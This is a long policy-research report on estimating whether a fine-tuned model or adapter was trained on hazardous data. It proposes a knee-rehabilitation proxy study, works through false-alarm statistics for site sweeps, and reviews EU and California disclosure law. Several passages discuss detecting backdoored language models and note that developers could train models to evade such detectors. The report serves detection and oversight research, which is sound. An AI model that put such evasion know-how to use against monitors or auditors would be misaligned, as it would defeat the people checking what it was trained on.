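As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that uses a language model's outputs, its weights or a learned prompt to estimate how much of its fine-tuning data was hazardous biology, chemistry or hacking material. In its review of earlier work, *QuanText* (Wang et al., September 2026) names only one study of property inference on large language models, PropInfer, which covered patients' gender and diagnoses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways to trace a released model's history: watermarks, comparisons that reveal which model it descends from, and cryptographic proofs of how the developer trained it. Only the proofs concern the training data, and the developer has to supply them.

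A few studies come close. Rane inferred which subject text adapters had trained on, but each had trained on only one. WARP estimates proportions, but its developers tested it only on harmless text and small, old models. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) deals with hazardous knowledge, comparing models before and after an attempt to remove it and describing the side effects. That comparison doesn't show how much hazardous text a model trained on.

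Researchers could fill much of this gap without making a dangerous model. They could run the full experiment on a harmless proxy and leave one small confirming test to an authorised body.

### Choosing the proxy and the near misses

Researchers have used harmless proxies for hazardous text, just as they have used age as a proxy for abuse images. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied whether removing text on a subject from a model's training data removes the model's ability in that subject. They used medicine in place of a dangerous subject, and biology as the neighbouring subject that the model should keep. They chose a proxy because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

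Medicine as a whole would be too easy a target, because hazardous text usually shares its subject with a lot of harmless text. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *BioTIER* when they wrote 542 questions to test whether AI models refuse the right biology requests. The questions that models should answer include "close-to-boundary" ones, which ask for general or commonly known information about risky topics. A text is usually hazardous because it combines a dangerous subject with enough practical detail to act on, so the proxy should also combine subject and detail.

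Knee rehabilitation would work. A record would have the property if its reply gives a usable exercise programme for recovering from a knee injury, with named exercises, repetitions and a timetable. There are two kinds of near miss: replies that explain a knee injury without giving a programme, and replies that give an equally detailed programme for the shoulder. Explanations of shoulder injuries complete the set. These are the numbers for a fine-tuning set of 5,000 records:

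| Share with the property | Knee programmes | Knee explanations | Shoulder programmes | Shoulder explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2,495 | 2,495 | 5 |
| 1% | 50 | 2,450 | 2,450 | 50 |
| 5% | 250 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 250 |
| 10% | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 25% | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |

In every row, half the records are about the knee and half contain a programme, so a method that detects only the subject, or only step-by-step instructions, will give the same result for all seven rows. The balance also keeps the total length of the text roughly constant, although programmes are probably longer than explanations.

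Few existing collections contain 2,500 knee programmes, so an AI model would have to write many of the records. It could turn each real patient's question into a knee version and a shoulder version, and answer each with and without a programme. The four versions would then share a writer and a tone. A different AI model should write each source's records so that the sources don't all share one style. Physiotherapists would check a sample of the labels.

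### The 630 adapters

The researchers would use three base models, five sources of text (such as a consultation website, hospital leaflets and journal articles) and two dataset sizes, 1,000 and 5,000 records. That makes 30 combinations, and each would get its own random seed. With seven proportions, there are 210 fine-tuning sets. The researchers would train one adapter on each set with each of three recipes, for a total of 7 × 30 × 3 = 630:

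1. Full-text training, on both the question and the reply.
2. Answers-only training.
3. Answers-only training, then preference training that teaches the model to decline requests for knee programmes.

The third recipe imitates safety training with a harmless refusal. It is needed because *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* showed that later preference training can shift an estimate based on outputs even when the fine-tuning set stays the same.

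The rank, learning rate and number of passes through the data should vary at random, so that none of them correlates with the proportion. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a hosting site and found that, of those whose rank they could determine, 88% had ranks of 4 to 64. The same range would be a reasonable choice for text.

The test has to leave whole sources out of the classifier's training data. In Rane's experiments, a classifier always identified from an adapter's weights which of 18 datasets the adapter was trained on, even when it had trained on a fresh sample of that dataset's records. But the classifier named the right subject only 42% of the time when the dataset was new to it. The test should also leave out whole training recipes, because Paul's classifier failed completely on adapters made by an unfamiliar method.

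Each base model would need its own meta-classifier. The researchers would train it on the 112 adapters from four of the sources and two of the recipes, then test it on the 14 that combine the remaining source with the remaining recipe. Repeating this for all 15 combinations would test every adapter once. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 training models for their backdoor classifiers, so 112 should be enough for a fair test of the method.

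### Comparing outputs, weights and prompts

Researchers have usually tested these methods on different models, so the scores are hard to compare. This test would use the same 210 fine-tuning sets for every method.

The simplest way to test outputs is to generate 6,000 texts from each model and count the knee programmes, as Huang and colleagues did for diagnoses. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a method that takes less computation. The base model and the fine-tuned model both read six example tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. Given this list, an AI reviewer caught 41 of 48 backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged one of 48 clean ones. Given only a one-page summary of the weights, the same reviewer caught none. Half of that page was blank for adapters because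 it described a part of the network that these adapters didn't change, so the result doesn't show that other ways of reading weights would fail.

The researchers could train one meta-classifier on the singular values of the weights and another on the directions. They could also try WARP, the method of Huang, Goyal and colleagues, with the four kinds of record as its four domains. To test learned prompts, they would train one soft prompt on each of the 210 sets, apply a meta-classifier to its vectors, and count what the prompted model writes.

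Each method should judge one adapter at a time, because an investigator with a suspicious upload rarely has a matching clean adapter to compare it with. In an earlier experiment that Bulut describes, an AI model identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when shown each model alone.

The researchers also need to check that each adapter learned its training data, for example by measuring how well it predicts knee programmes it hasn't seen. Bulut tried to teach one harmless rule to 16 models, and only three learned it. If an adapter learned nothing about knee programmes, failing to detect them is little evidence about whether the method works.

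### What it would cost

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model of DNA sequences and reported the time on an H100, a standard data-centre GPU. Fifty training steps took 0.72 GPU-hours and 2,000 steps took 28.9. Applying these figures to the study gives a wide range:

| | Training runs | GPU-hours at 50 steps | GPU-hours at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main adapters | 630 | 454 | 18,207 |
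| Learned prompts | 210 | 151 | 6,069 |
| Extra clean adapters | 628 | 452 | 18,149 |
| Total | 1,468 | 1,057 | 42,425 |

Assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the total is between about $3,200 and $127,000. The next part explains the extra clean adapters.

The lower figure is probably closer. Wei and colleagues trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens, far longer than a medical dialogue. ChatDoctor's medical stage took 18 GPU-hours on the older A100 to process 300,000 dialogues, counting repeats. At that speed, three passes over 3,000 records, the average here, would take about half a GPU-hour, or 340 GPU-hours for the 630 adapters.

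Generating 6,000 texts from each main adapter would add 80 to 190 GPU-hours at the speed Huang and colleagues reported. The word-frequency attack uses 300,000 texts per model, so it would need 50 times as many GPU-hours and could easily take more compute than the training. Preference training and labelling are also extra.

Bulut fine-tuned and checked 1,520 copies of a 270-million-parameter model in 38.5 hours on one workstation. At that rate, a pilot with 630 adapters would take about 16 hours, but its results might not hold for a larger model.

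### How many clean models a 1% limit requires

Ninety of the 630 adapters contain no knee programmes. Even if a method flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the researchers need enough clean models that a method with a 1% rate would probably have made a mistake. With no false alarms, that means

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1

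or 299 clean models. This plan is risky, because one unlucky false alarm would spoil it. A larger test can allow for a mistake or two:

| False alarms allowed | Clean models needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

With 628 clean adapters, a very good method would almost certainly pass, but one with a true rate of 0.5%, which meets the 1% standard, would still fail more often than not. Bulut's test shows how demanding this standard is. The reviewer flagged 7 of 320 clean models, which put the upper limit at 4.07%. To get that limit below 1% with 320 models, the reviewer could not have flagged any.

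The researchers should train these clean adapters on text from new sources, after settling on the method and its threshold. They can also vary the mix of knee explanations, shoulder programmes and shoulder explanations freely among the adapters. If the false alarms then come mostly from adapters with many knee explanations, the method is partly detecting the subject.

The calculation assumes that the clean models are independent. Six hundred adapters made from five collections of text would give much less assurance than the table suggests, because one odd collection could trigger many false alarms at once. When Rane treated every adapter as independent, the 95% interval for the weight classifier's accuracy was 25% to 58%. When he allowed for adapters that shared a dataset, it widened to 19% to 64%, which includes the 20% expected from guessing.

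### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Paul and Bulut both set their criteria before seeing results, and this study should too. A reasonable definition of success is that the method raises no more than two false alarms on the 628 clean adapters and, when trained without the source and recipe of the adapters being tested, flags at least 72 of the 90 whose training data was 5% knee programmes. Requiring 80% detection at a 5% share is a judgement about what would be useful to a hosting site. A regulator looking for any hazardous records would care more about the 0.1% sets, the smaller of which contain a single knee programme. The method would almost certainly fail on these sets, but the result would give a measured detection limit.

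Evaluators should report errors in the estimated proportion separately for each level. Someone who always answered 5% would have an average error of 12 percentage points across the seven levels, mostly from the 25% and 50% sets. A method could easily have a lower average error than that and still be useless for proportions below 10%.

The study would fail if no method could separate the 10% sets from the 0% sets. For a single recipe there are 30 adapters at each level, and guessing would produce an AUROC above about 0.62 only one time in 20. If the best method scored below that with unseen sources, outsiders would be very unlikely to detect smaller shares of hazardous text in the same way. Before drawing that conclusion, the researchers should check that the method can distinguish an all-knee set from an all-shoulder set. If it can't, the code or the features may be at fault.

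A high score could also come from something other than content. If a method works on familiar sources but not on a new one, it has learned to recognise the sources. If its score tracks the rank or learning rate, it is detecting the training settings. A classifier trained only on rank-16 adapters labelled all five of Rane's rank-64 adapters as medical, though only one was. Shuffling the labels is another useful check. It should lower the detector's AUROC to 0.50, as it did for Africa and colleagues.

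Controls can fail as well. To test whether the AI reviewer was only reacting to suspicious words, Bulut trained clean models on answers that contained those words as often as a backdoored model's answers did. The reviewer flagged only 5 of 640, but the words appeared on just 2 of the 736 pages made from models of this kind, so the control barely tested whether the words would trigger a flag. In the knee study, the researchers should confirm that the near misses change the features a method uses.

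### The confirming test

If a classifier trained on knee programmes succeeded, it would show that the method can pick out a narrow kind of text from a fine-tuned model, but someone would still have to try the method on hazardous text. Only a body authorised to hold such text and able to secure the resulting models, such as a government laboratory or an AI security institute, should do this. Authorised organisations played this role in the tests on real CSAM adapters. AI companies have also trained riskier versions of their own models for testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-120b further on biology data to see how capable it could become.

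The researchers would give the authorised body their finished code and a written prediction of the results. The body would use the smallest base model on which the method had worked, train 30 adapters on data that was 5% hazardous, report only how many the method flagged, and destroy the adapters. If the method flagged 24 of the 30, its true catch rate would probably be between 61% and 92%, which is imprecise but enough to show whether it still works on hazardous data. The researchers could make the clean adapters themselves from ordinary virology or security text, so the false-alarm test can be as large as before.

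The number of hazardous models the body must train depends on the method. In the knee study, the meta-classifier for one base model learns from 96 adapters trained on some of the target text. An equivalent detector for hazardous text would need a similar number of hazardous adapters before the test could begin. Counting outputs and the simpler version of WARP need none, although WARP does need sample texts. If either method performed nearly as well as the meta-classifiers on knee programmes, it would be the better choice for the hazardous-text test.

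### What knee programmes can't settle

The knee proxy could underestimate the trace left by hazardous text, because base models' training data contains plenty about knees and probably much less about making a nerve agent. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on web text with and without its medical content, and the largest filtered models scored near chance on medical exams. Fine-tuning both kinds of model on the same knee datasets would show how much prior knowledge weakens the trace.

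Other differences probably make the proxy too optimistic. Knee programmes resemble one another, whereas hazardous records could cover dozens of unrelated subjects. Physiotherapists would also agree on what counts as a programme far more often than experts agree on what counts as hazardous. The study covers only adapters and learned prompts, and results for one kind of release may not hold for another. Using the weights, Bulut's reviewer caught 40 of 47 backdoored models when all the transformer layers had been fine-tuned, but caught none of the adapters.

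The design also assumes that developers are not trying to hide what they trained on. The third recipe changes what the model will write, but a developer who knew about the test could train the model specifically to evade it. Measuring how well that works would take another experiment, in which one team builds the detector and another tries to hide training on knee programmes from it.

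## What a flag or a clean result shows

Suppose a site hosts 100,000 adapters, and 100 of them are specialised to produce CSAM. Its detector flags all 100, along with 999 (1%) of the harmless adapters. Only 100 of the 1,099 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

The 100 harmful adapters are an assumption, but the total number of adapters is realistic. According to *Evaluation without Generation*, Civitai has reported hundreds of thousands of new adapters trained in one month.

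### How often a flag is right

The answer depends on the share of adapters that are harmful (π), the share of those that the detector catches (c), and its false-alarm rate on harmless adapters (f):

chance that a flag is right = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

The table assumes that the detector catches every harmful adapter:

| False-alarm rate | False flags among 99,900 harmless adapters | Chance a flag is right, if 1 adapter in 1,000 is harmful | Chance a flag is right, if 3 in 10 are harmful |
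|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% | 98% |
| 4.21% | 4,206 | 2% | 91% |

The bottom row uses the rate at which Gaussian probing classified harmless FLUX.1-dev adapters as CSAM. The comparison group had about 1,000 adapters, and if half of them were harmless, the true rate could be from about 3% to 6%.

The last column might describe uploads from accounts that a child-protection body had already reported. A flag from the same detector is strong evidence there but weak evidence in a sweep of the whole site. But the false-alarm rate may be higher among suspicious accounts, because harmless adapters that attract suspicion probably look more like harmful ones.

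A second test can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes. If another detector also catches everything and has a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first's, it will clear all but about 10 of the 999 false flags. A model flagged by both then has about a 91% chance of having been trained on hazardous data. But two classifiers trained on the same collection of adapters will tend to make the same mistakes, and in the worst case the second test adds nothing.

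Clean results are nearly always right in a sweep like this, but mainly because harmful adapters are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would be correct for 99.9% of the adapters. Suppose a real detector missed 15 of the 100 harmful adapters and returned 98,916 clean results. About one in 6,600 of the adapters with clean results would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 before the test. That is a real improvement, but the site would still be hosting the 15 that the detector missed.

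### What a perfect catch rate leaves open

Gaussian probing caught all the CSAM adapters available for each image generator: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. If a detector's true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of n independent adapters is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still give a perfect score 5% of the time is therefore

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

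This gives about 15% for 18 adapters, 8% for 34 and 4% for 74. Pooling the three groups to get a lower figure would be a mistake because each generator had its own classifier.

These limits assume that the adapters are independent, so that a detector's success on one does not predict its success on another. Adapters that the same maker trained with the same tool and overlapping pictures are not independent. If the 18 came from five makers, and the detector always caught either all of a maker's adapters or none, the test would contain only five independent results, and the limit would rise from 15% to 45%. The adapters' origins are secret, so outsiders can't work out which figure is closer.

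The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, so a maker with several adapters would probably have had some in both the training and test sets. The authorised organisations that hold the adapters could check whether this affected the results by leaving out one maker at a time. They could report only the number of misses, without revealing anything about where the adapters came from.

The calculation also assumes that the adapters in the test are typical. Child-protection bodies know only about adapters that someone has found, which may be easier to recognise than those still circulating privately, and a larger sample of found adapters would not correct for any such difference.

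### Why a flag can be wrong

These limits concern chance, but many errors have a cause that an investigator can look for. Four causes of false flags recur in the research:

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Related but harmless subject | The detector flags a virology tutor or an adapter for children's portraits | Run it on harmless adapters from the same subject and count the flags |
| Shared source | A harmless adapter used pictures from a collection that also supplied the detector's harmful examples | Retrain the detector without that source and test the adapter again |
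| Training recipe | The adapter has a high rank and learning rate, like most of the harmful examples | Train harmless data with the same recipe and see whether the detector flags the result |
| Safety data | The developer used dangerous requests to teach refusals, or hazardous text to suppress knowledge | Compare the model's refusals and hazardous knowledge with those of the base model |

The errors from these causes aren't spread evenly. A site-wide false-alarm rate of 1% could be close to zero for landscapes and 20% for children's portraits. A photographer with ten adapters for children's portraits might then have two wrongly flagged, and a moderator could easily take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

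A classifier can start making errors as soon as people change how they train their models. When the researchers rescaled the Civitai adapters so that each layer's change had the same size, the false-alarm rate of the classifier based on raw weights rose by 20%, even though the adapters' subject matter was the same.

For safety data, the check shows what the training did to the model but can't show that the detector was wrong about the data.

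### Why a clean result can be wrong

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Small share | Five hazardous records in 5,000 | Add known shares to harmless sets and find the smallest that the detector flags |
| Diluted set | Thousands of hazardous records among many more harmless ones | Keep the hazardous records fixed, add harmless ones, and see when the flag disappears |
| Unfamiliar training method | The developer trained the model in a way that none of the detector's examples did | Train a known positive by that method and run the detector on it |
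| Data already in the base model | Fine-tuning repeats material the base model learned earlier, so little changes | Measure how well the base model already predicts such text, then fine-tune it on a sample and run the detector |

A diluted set is a separate problem from a small share because it may still contain enough hazardous records to teach the model something. In mixtures, the traces that the Activation Difference Lens detects faded even though two of the three models kept much of what they had learned.

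Suri and colleagues used small classifiers to measure how much accuracy their attack lost when the target was trained by an unfamiliar method. On census records, the attack was right 86.9% of the time when the investigator's shadow models had about the same capacity to learn as the target, and 72.7% when they didn't. On celebrity photographs, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.0% when the investigator built on a ready-made network but the target's owner had trained from scratch. By the leaked-records measure, that result fell from 3.2 records to 0.5. The accuracy figures count both false flags and false clean results, and a mismatch can cause either. It can also make a method fail completely, as with Paul's classifier and the steering adapters.

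All four checks in this table need a known positive, which is a model deliberately trained on the thing the detector is meant to find. Most investigators can't make one with hazardous data and will have to use a proxy such as the knee programmes. Without a known positive, they can't tell a clean result from the output of a detector that doesn't work.

### From data to danger

Even a correct flag doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. Recent experiments on filtered training data help answer that question. Researchers leave dual-use material out of a base model's training, measure which abilities the model lacks as a result, and then fine-tune it to see whether it gains them.

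Leaving material out of the training data lowers a model's ability in that subject. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead of single tokens, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the compute.

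*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment that is closer to the real concern. The researchers trained models of five sizes to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then tested how well each model ranked mutations by their measured effects. Leaving out viral proteins lowered the largest model's average rank correlation on viruses by 0.124 but barely changed its results on other proteins. The three smallest models showed no significant drop.

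The effect also varied widely between groups of viruses. For the largest model, the correlation fell by 0.342 on retroviruses but only 0.018 on the family that includes influenza. An investigator could not have predicted either figure from the exact proportion of viral data the developer had used.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 GPU and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and didn't count the cost of finding the data, though most of it is public. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this kind of filtering as slowing or deterring misuse rather than blocking it.

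These results support taking a flag seriously, since a small amount of the right data can restore an ability that the model's developer withheld. But in other experiments, hazardous data had much less effect.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2, an open model of DNA sequences, on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. Evo 2's developers had excluded such viruses from its training. On 12 held-out viruses, the median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55. DNA has four letters, so random guessing would give a perplexity of 4. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria scored 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models wasn't statistically significant.

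They then tested whether the model could identify which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies. Its AUROC was 0.59, compared with about 0.5 before fine-tuning and 0.8 for an existing specialised tool. A detector that flagged this model would be right about the fine-tuning data, all of which was hazardous, even though the model was much worse at this task than the existing tool.

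Wei and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning depends on how closely the new data matches the target. They tested Evo 2 with their benchmark BioRiskEval, which measures how well a model predicts virus sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence. After 50 training steps on related species, the model predicted a held-out species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. When the held-out viruses belonged to a different genus, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity by only about 20% in one virus family, and 2,000 steps did not reduce it significantly in another.

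For language models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and the models were far more resistant to regaining the knowledge than models with safeguards added after training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50, so this resistance is more useful for interpreting a flag than for stopping a determined attacker. A filtered model can be trained on only dual-use text for 10,000 steps and still have less knowledge of the subject than an ordinary unfiltered model.

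### Dangerous models with clean data

A model can also become more capable without any hazardous fine-tuning data. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking to suppress dual-use biology in a model that had learned it, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned. The fine-tuning set contained no hazardous data, so even a perfect property inference attack would have given a clean result.

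Maiwald and colleagues saw a weaker version of this in their largest filtered model. After they fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned. On a second set of viral tests, it closed 33% of the gap. The filtered model was still well behind an unfiltered one given the same fine-tuning, so the missing data continued to matter.

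In other cases the ability may already be in the base model. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses for 2,000 steps, which raised the correlation between its predictions and measured mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164. But they reached 0.159 without fine-tuning, on a slightly different set of mutations, by training a simple linear probe to predict these effects from the model's internal activity. They conclude that the knowledge was present despite the filtering.

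Their control suggests a more modest reading. The same kind of probe scored about 0.10 on Llama-3.1-8B, a text model with no training on DNA sequences. The probe could therefore get roughly two thirds of its score without a DNA model, presumably because it learned from 5,600 labelled mutations. Wei and colleagues also say that their results don't show a real-world threat, since even the improved correlations are low.

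An investigator therefore has to measure ability directly, but those measurements also have weaknesses. WMDP-Bio offers four answers to each question, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest one scores 46%. Black and colleagues see a problem with relying on average scores, because someone seeking a weapon could tolerate many failures for one success, while someone developing a vaccine needs a model that is usually right. They call for "rule-out" evaluations, sensitive enough to show that a particular harm is absent or acceptably unlikely, and no property inference test comes close to meeting that standard.

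### What each grade of evidence supports

| Evidence | Action it can support |
|---|---|
| One flag, from a detector with a known false-alarm rate on similar adapters | Putting the adapter in a queue for review |
| A flag that survives the checks for subject, source and recipe, or a second flag from a different kind of test | Asking the developer about the data |
| The same, plus outside evidence such as the adapter's description, the uploader's other files or a lawful test of what it can do | Removal |
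| The training data, training logs or testimony | Legal action over what the developer trained on |

**Review.** Even a weak flag helps reviewers decide which adapters to check first. In the opening example, spending half an hour on every adapter would take 50,000 hours. Reviewing only the flagged ones would take 550 hours, or about 2,150 if the false-alarm rate were 4.21%. When reviewers suspect CSAM, they can't generate images to check, so they need other evidence or an authorised body to send the file to.

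An honest developer can answer a question about training data with little effort, and could quickly clear up a false flag by sharing a training log or a sample of records. The question should be neutral, because the developer is probably innocent if the only evidence is one flag from a sweep. If CSAM is suspected, it is safer to go to the authorities first, since a question would alert a guilty uploader, who could then destroy the evidence.

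A site needs only good reason to think that an adapter breaks its rules before removing it. A rule against models that can produce abuse images is easier to apply than one about training data. For dual-use text, the site should also have some evidence that the model gives more help than its base model does.

**Legal action.** In English and American courts, a civil claimant generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A 9% chance doesn't meet even the civil standard. A 98% chance may not be enough either, because it assumes that 3 in 10 of the adapters were harmful, which the defence could reasonably dispute. The flag could still help investigators decide where to look for the data itself.

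A clean result supports much less than a flag does. It can justify moving an adapter down the queue, or support a limited statement, such as that a test able to detect a 5% share of hazardous data under three named training recipes found none. It isn't enough to certify that the fine-tuning set contained no hazardous data.

### Acting on a flag alone

The case for acting immediately is strongest for CSAM. Once people have downloaded an adapter, nobody can recall the copies, and the harm to the children depicted may continue for years. Wrongly delaying an upload usually sets its maker back a few days. At a 1% false-alarm rate, immediate removal does more good than harm if leaving a harmful adapter up is more than about 10 times as bad as removing a harmless one. At a 4.21% rate, the threshold is about 42 times. Many people would consider child abuse harmful enough to meet either threshold.

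The objections mostly concern what happens when a site does this thousands of times. The same groups of innocent users would bear most of the mistakes, and a public accusation of making abuse material is hard to undo. *Evaluation without Generation* warns that, without clear policies and human oversight, automated filtering could drift towards censorship. Reporting every flag would also overwhelm the authorities. The US clearinghouse for such reports received 67,000 about AI-generated CSAM in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before, and one sweep of 100,000 adapters at the 4.21% rate would add more than 4,000 false reports.

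Automatic removal also helps people who want to evade the detector. An uploader who sees an adapter disappear within seconds can change the file and try again until it stays up. A site can make this harder by holding all new uploads for the same length of time, whether or not the detector flags them.

Holding flagged image adapters briefly and privately, then having a person review them, gets most of the benefit of immediate removal with much less harm to innocent users. The case for doing the same with text adapters is weak for now because nobody has measured a false-alarm rate for detecting hazardous text in fine-tuning data. Without one, a site couldn't tell whether its flags were right half the time or almost never.

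## What fine-tuners must disclose now, and what they do disclose

A flag is easier to interpret if the developer has already said what data they used. As of December 2026, two laws, the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, require some developers to publish a summary of their training data. Lawmakers wrote both mainly with copyright, privacy and bias in mind. Neither requires a developer to say whether the data was hazardous, and the AI Act's requirement doesn't apply to most people who fine-tune models.

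To see what the laws would reveal, suppose a small firm takes an open language model with eight billion parameters, trains an adapter on 50,000 question-and-answer pairs about virology, and releases it for anyone to download. In 2,500 of the pairs (5%), the answer gives laboratory detail that most reviewers would call hazardous.

| | EU AI Act | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it apply to the firm? | Almost certainly not | Probably |
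| Size of the fine-tuning set | A tick in the box for under 1 billion tokens | Number of records, which can be a range |
| Subject of the data | General description | General description |
| Hazardous proportion | Not required | Not required |
| Illegal content | Steps taken to avoid or remove it | Not required |
| Trade secrets | Less detail for licensed and private data | No exemption, but a high-level summary is enough |
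| Who can act on a bad summary | The EU's AI Office | The state attorney general, or a private party who lost money |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation |

(The European column shows what the firm would have to state if the law did apply to it.)

### The European summary

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content, even if it is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers both base-model and fine-tuning data.

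The firm in the example started from someone else's model, so it must publish a summary only if it changed the model enough to become the provider of the result. The Commission's separate guidelines, also from July 2025, generally set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the firm is far below that threshold. Its records average 300 tokens each and it trains on them three times, which comes to 45 million tokens. Each token takes about the same computation in both cases, so training the adapter took roughly 1/333,000 as much as training the base model. The firm would have to train on more than 100,000 times as much text before it had to publish a summary.

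Computing power is a poor guide to how much a small dataset can add to a model. Maiwald and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning filtered protein models with little computing power.

A fine-tuner who crossed the threshold would have to describe only their own data and link to the base model's summary. They would have to name a public dataset if it made up more than 3% of their public text. They could describe a private supplier's records in general terms unless the dataset was already publicly known. If another company's AI model wrote the records, they would name that model. The European Commission chose not to require the exact mix of sources in any of these cases.

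The 3% rule can spare a company from naming the public datasets it used for fine-tuning if it trains a base model, fine-tunes it itself and publishes a single summary for both stages. If such a company used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it would have to name a public dataset only if that dataset exceeded 300 billion tokens, which is far larger than any ordinary fine-tuning set. A hazardous fine-tuning set could therefore go unnamed, covered only by the general description of "other" datasets.

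The form comes closest to covering hazardous data in its section on illegal content, where providers describe what they did to keep out material that is illegal under EU law. The instructions mention CSAM and terrorist content. These descriptions give readers some idea of a provider's precautions, but not of what got past them. The section also leaves out most hazardous biology data, which is legal to possess.

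The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, although providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025. It can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and demand changes. But it doesn't check whether particular content went into the training data, so a routine review would be unlikely to reveal that a provider had left out a dataset.

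### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California, even for free, must first post a high-level summary of its training data on their own website. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models.

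The law also covers fine-tuning. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, and fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. The law firm Goodwin (2025) warned that this could cover a vast number of businesses that build on the leading models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) interprets the law more narrowly, describing late amendments as limiting the duty to a system's original developer. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the definition in the final text.

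The firm could still argue that it never released a "system", because an adapter can't generate anything until a user attaches it to the base model. It could also argue that the change was too small to be material, but not if it had advertised the adapter as much better at virology.

If those arguments failed, the firm would have to cover 12 topics. They include the sources or owners of the data, the number and kinds of records, when the firm collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, whether it cleaned them and why, and whether it used synthetic data. None of the 12 is about whether the data is dangerous or illegal. The firm could probably comply by giving short answers on copyright and personal information and writing that it used about 50,000 question-and-answer pairs on virology, some licensed and some AI-generated, which it collected in 2026. A reviewer who read this would know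 to look at the adapter more closely, but a firm with a harmless virology tutor would publish the same description.

Enforcement is weaker than in Europe. AB 2013 names no agency and sets no penalty, so the attorney general would probably have to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law. California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance and bring cases. Shen and colleagues explain that private parties can sue only if the missing disclosure itself caused them to lose money, and can win only an injunction or restitution. Someone harmed by a misuse of the virology adapter could hardly show that a better summary would have prevented it.

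### The challenge from xAI

The law may not survive in its present form. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block it, arguing that California is forcing the company to speak, that the 12 topics are too vague, and that publishing trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of its property. xAI says rivals could use even a partial account of its sources to learn what data to collect.

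In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than political speech, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

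The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so even a ruling for California would leave the constitutional questions open. Developers have to keep publishing summaries in the meantime.

### Laws about danger, and laws about data quality

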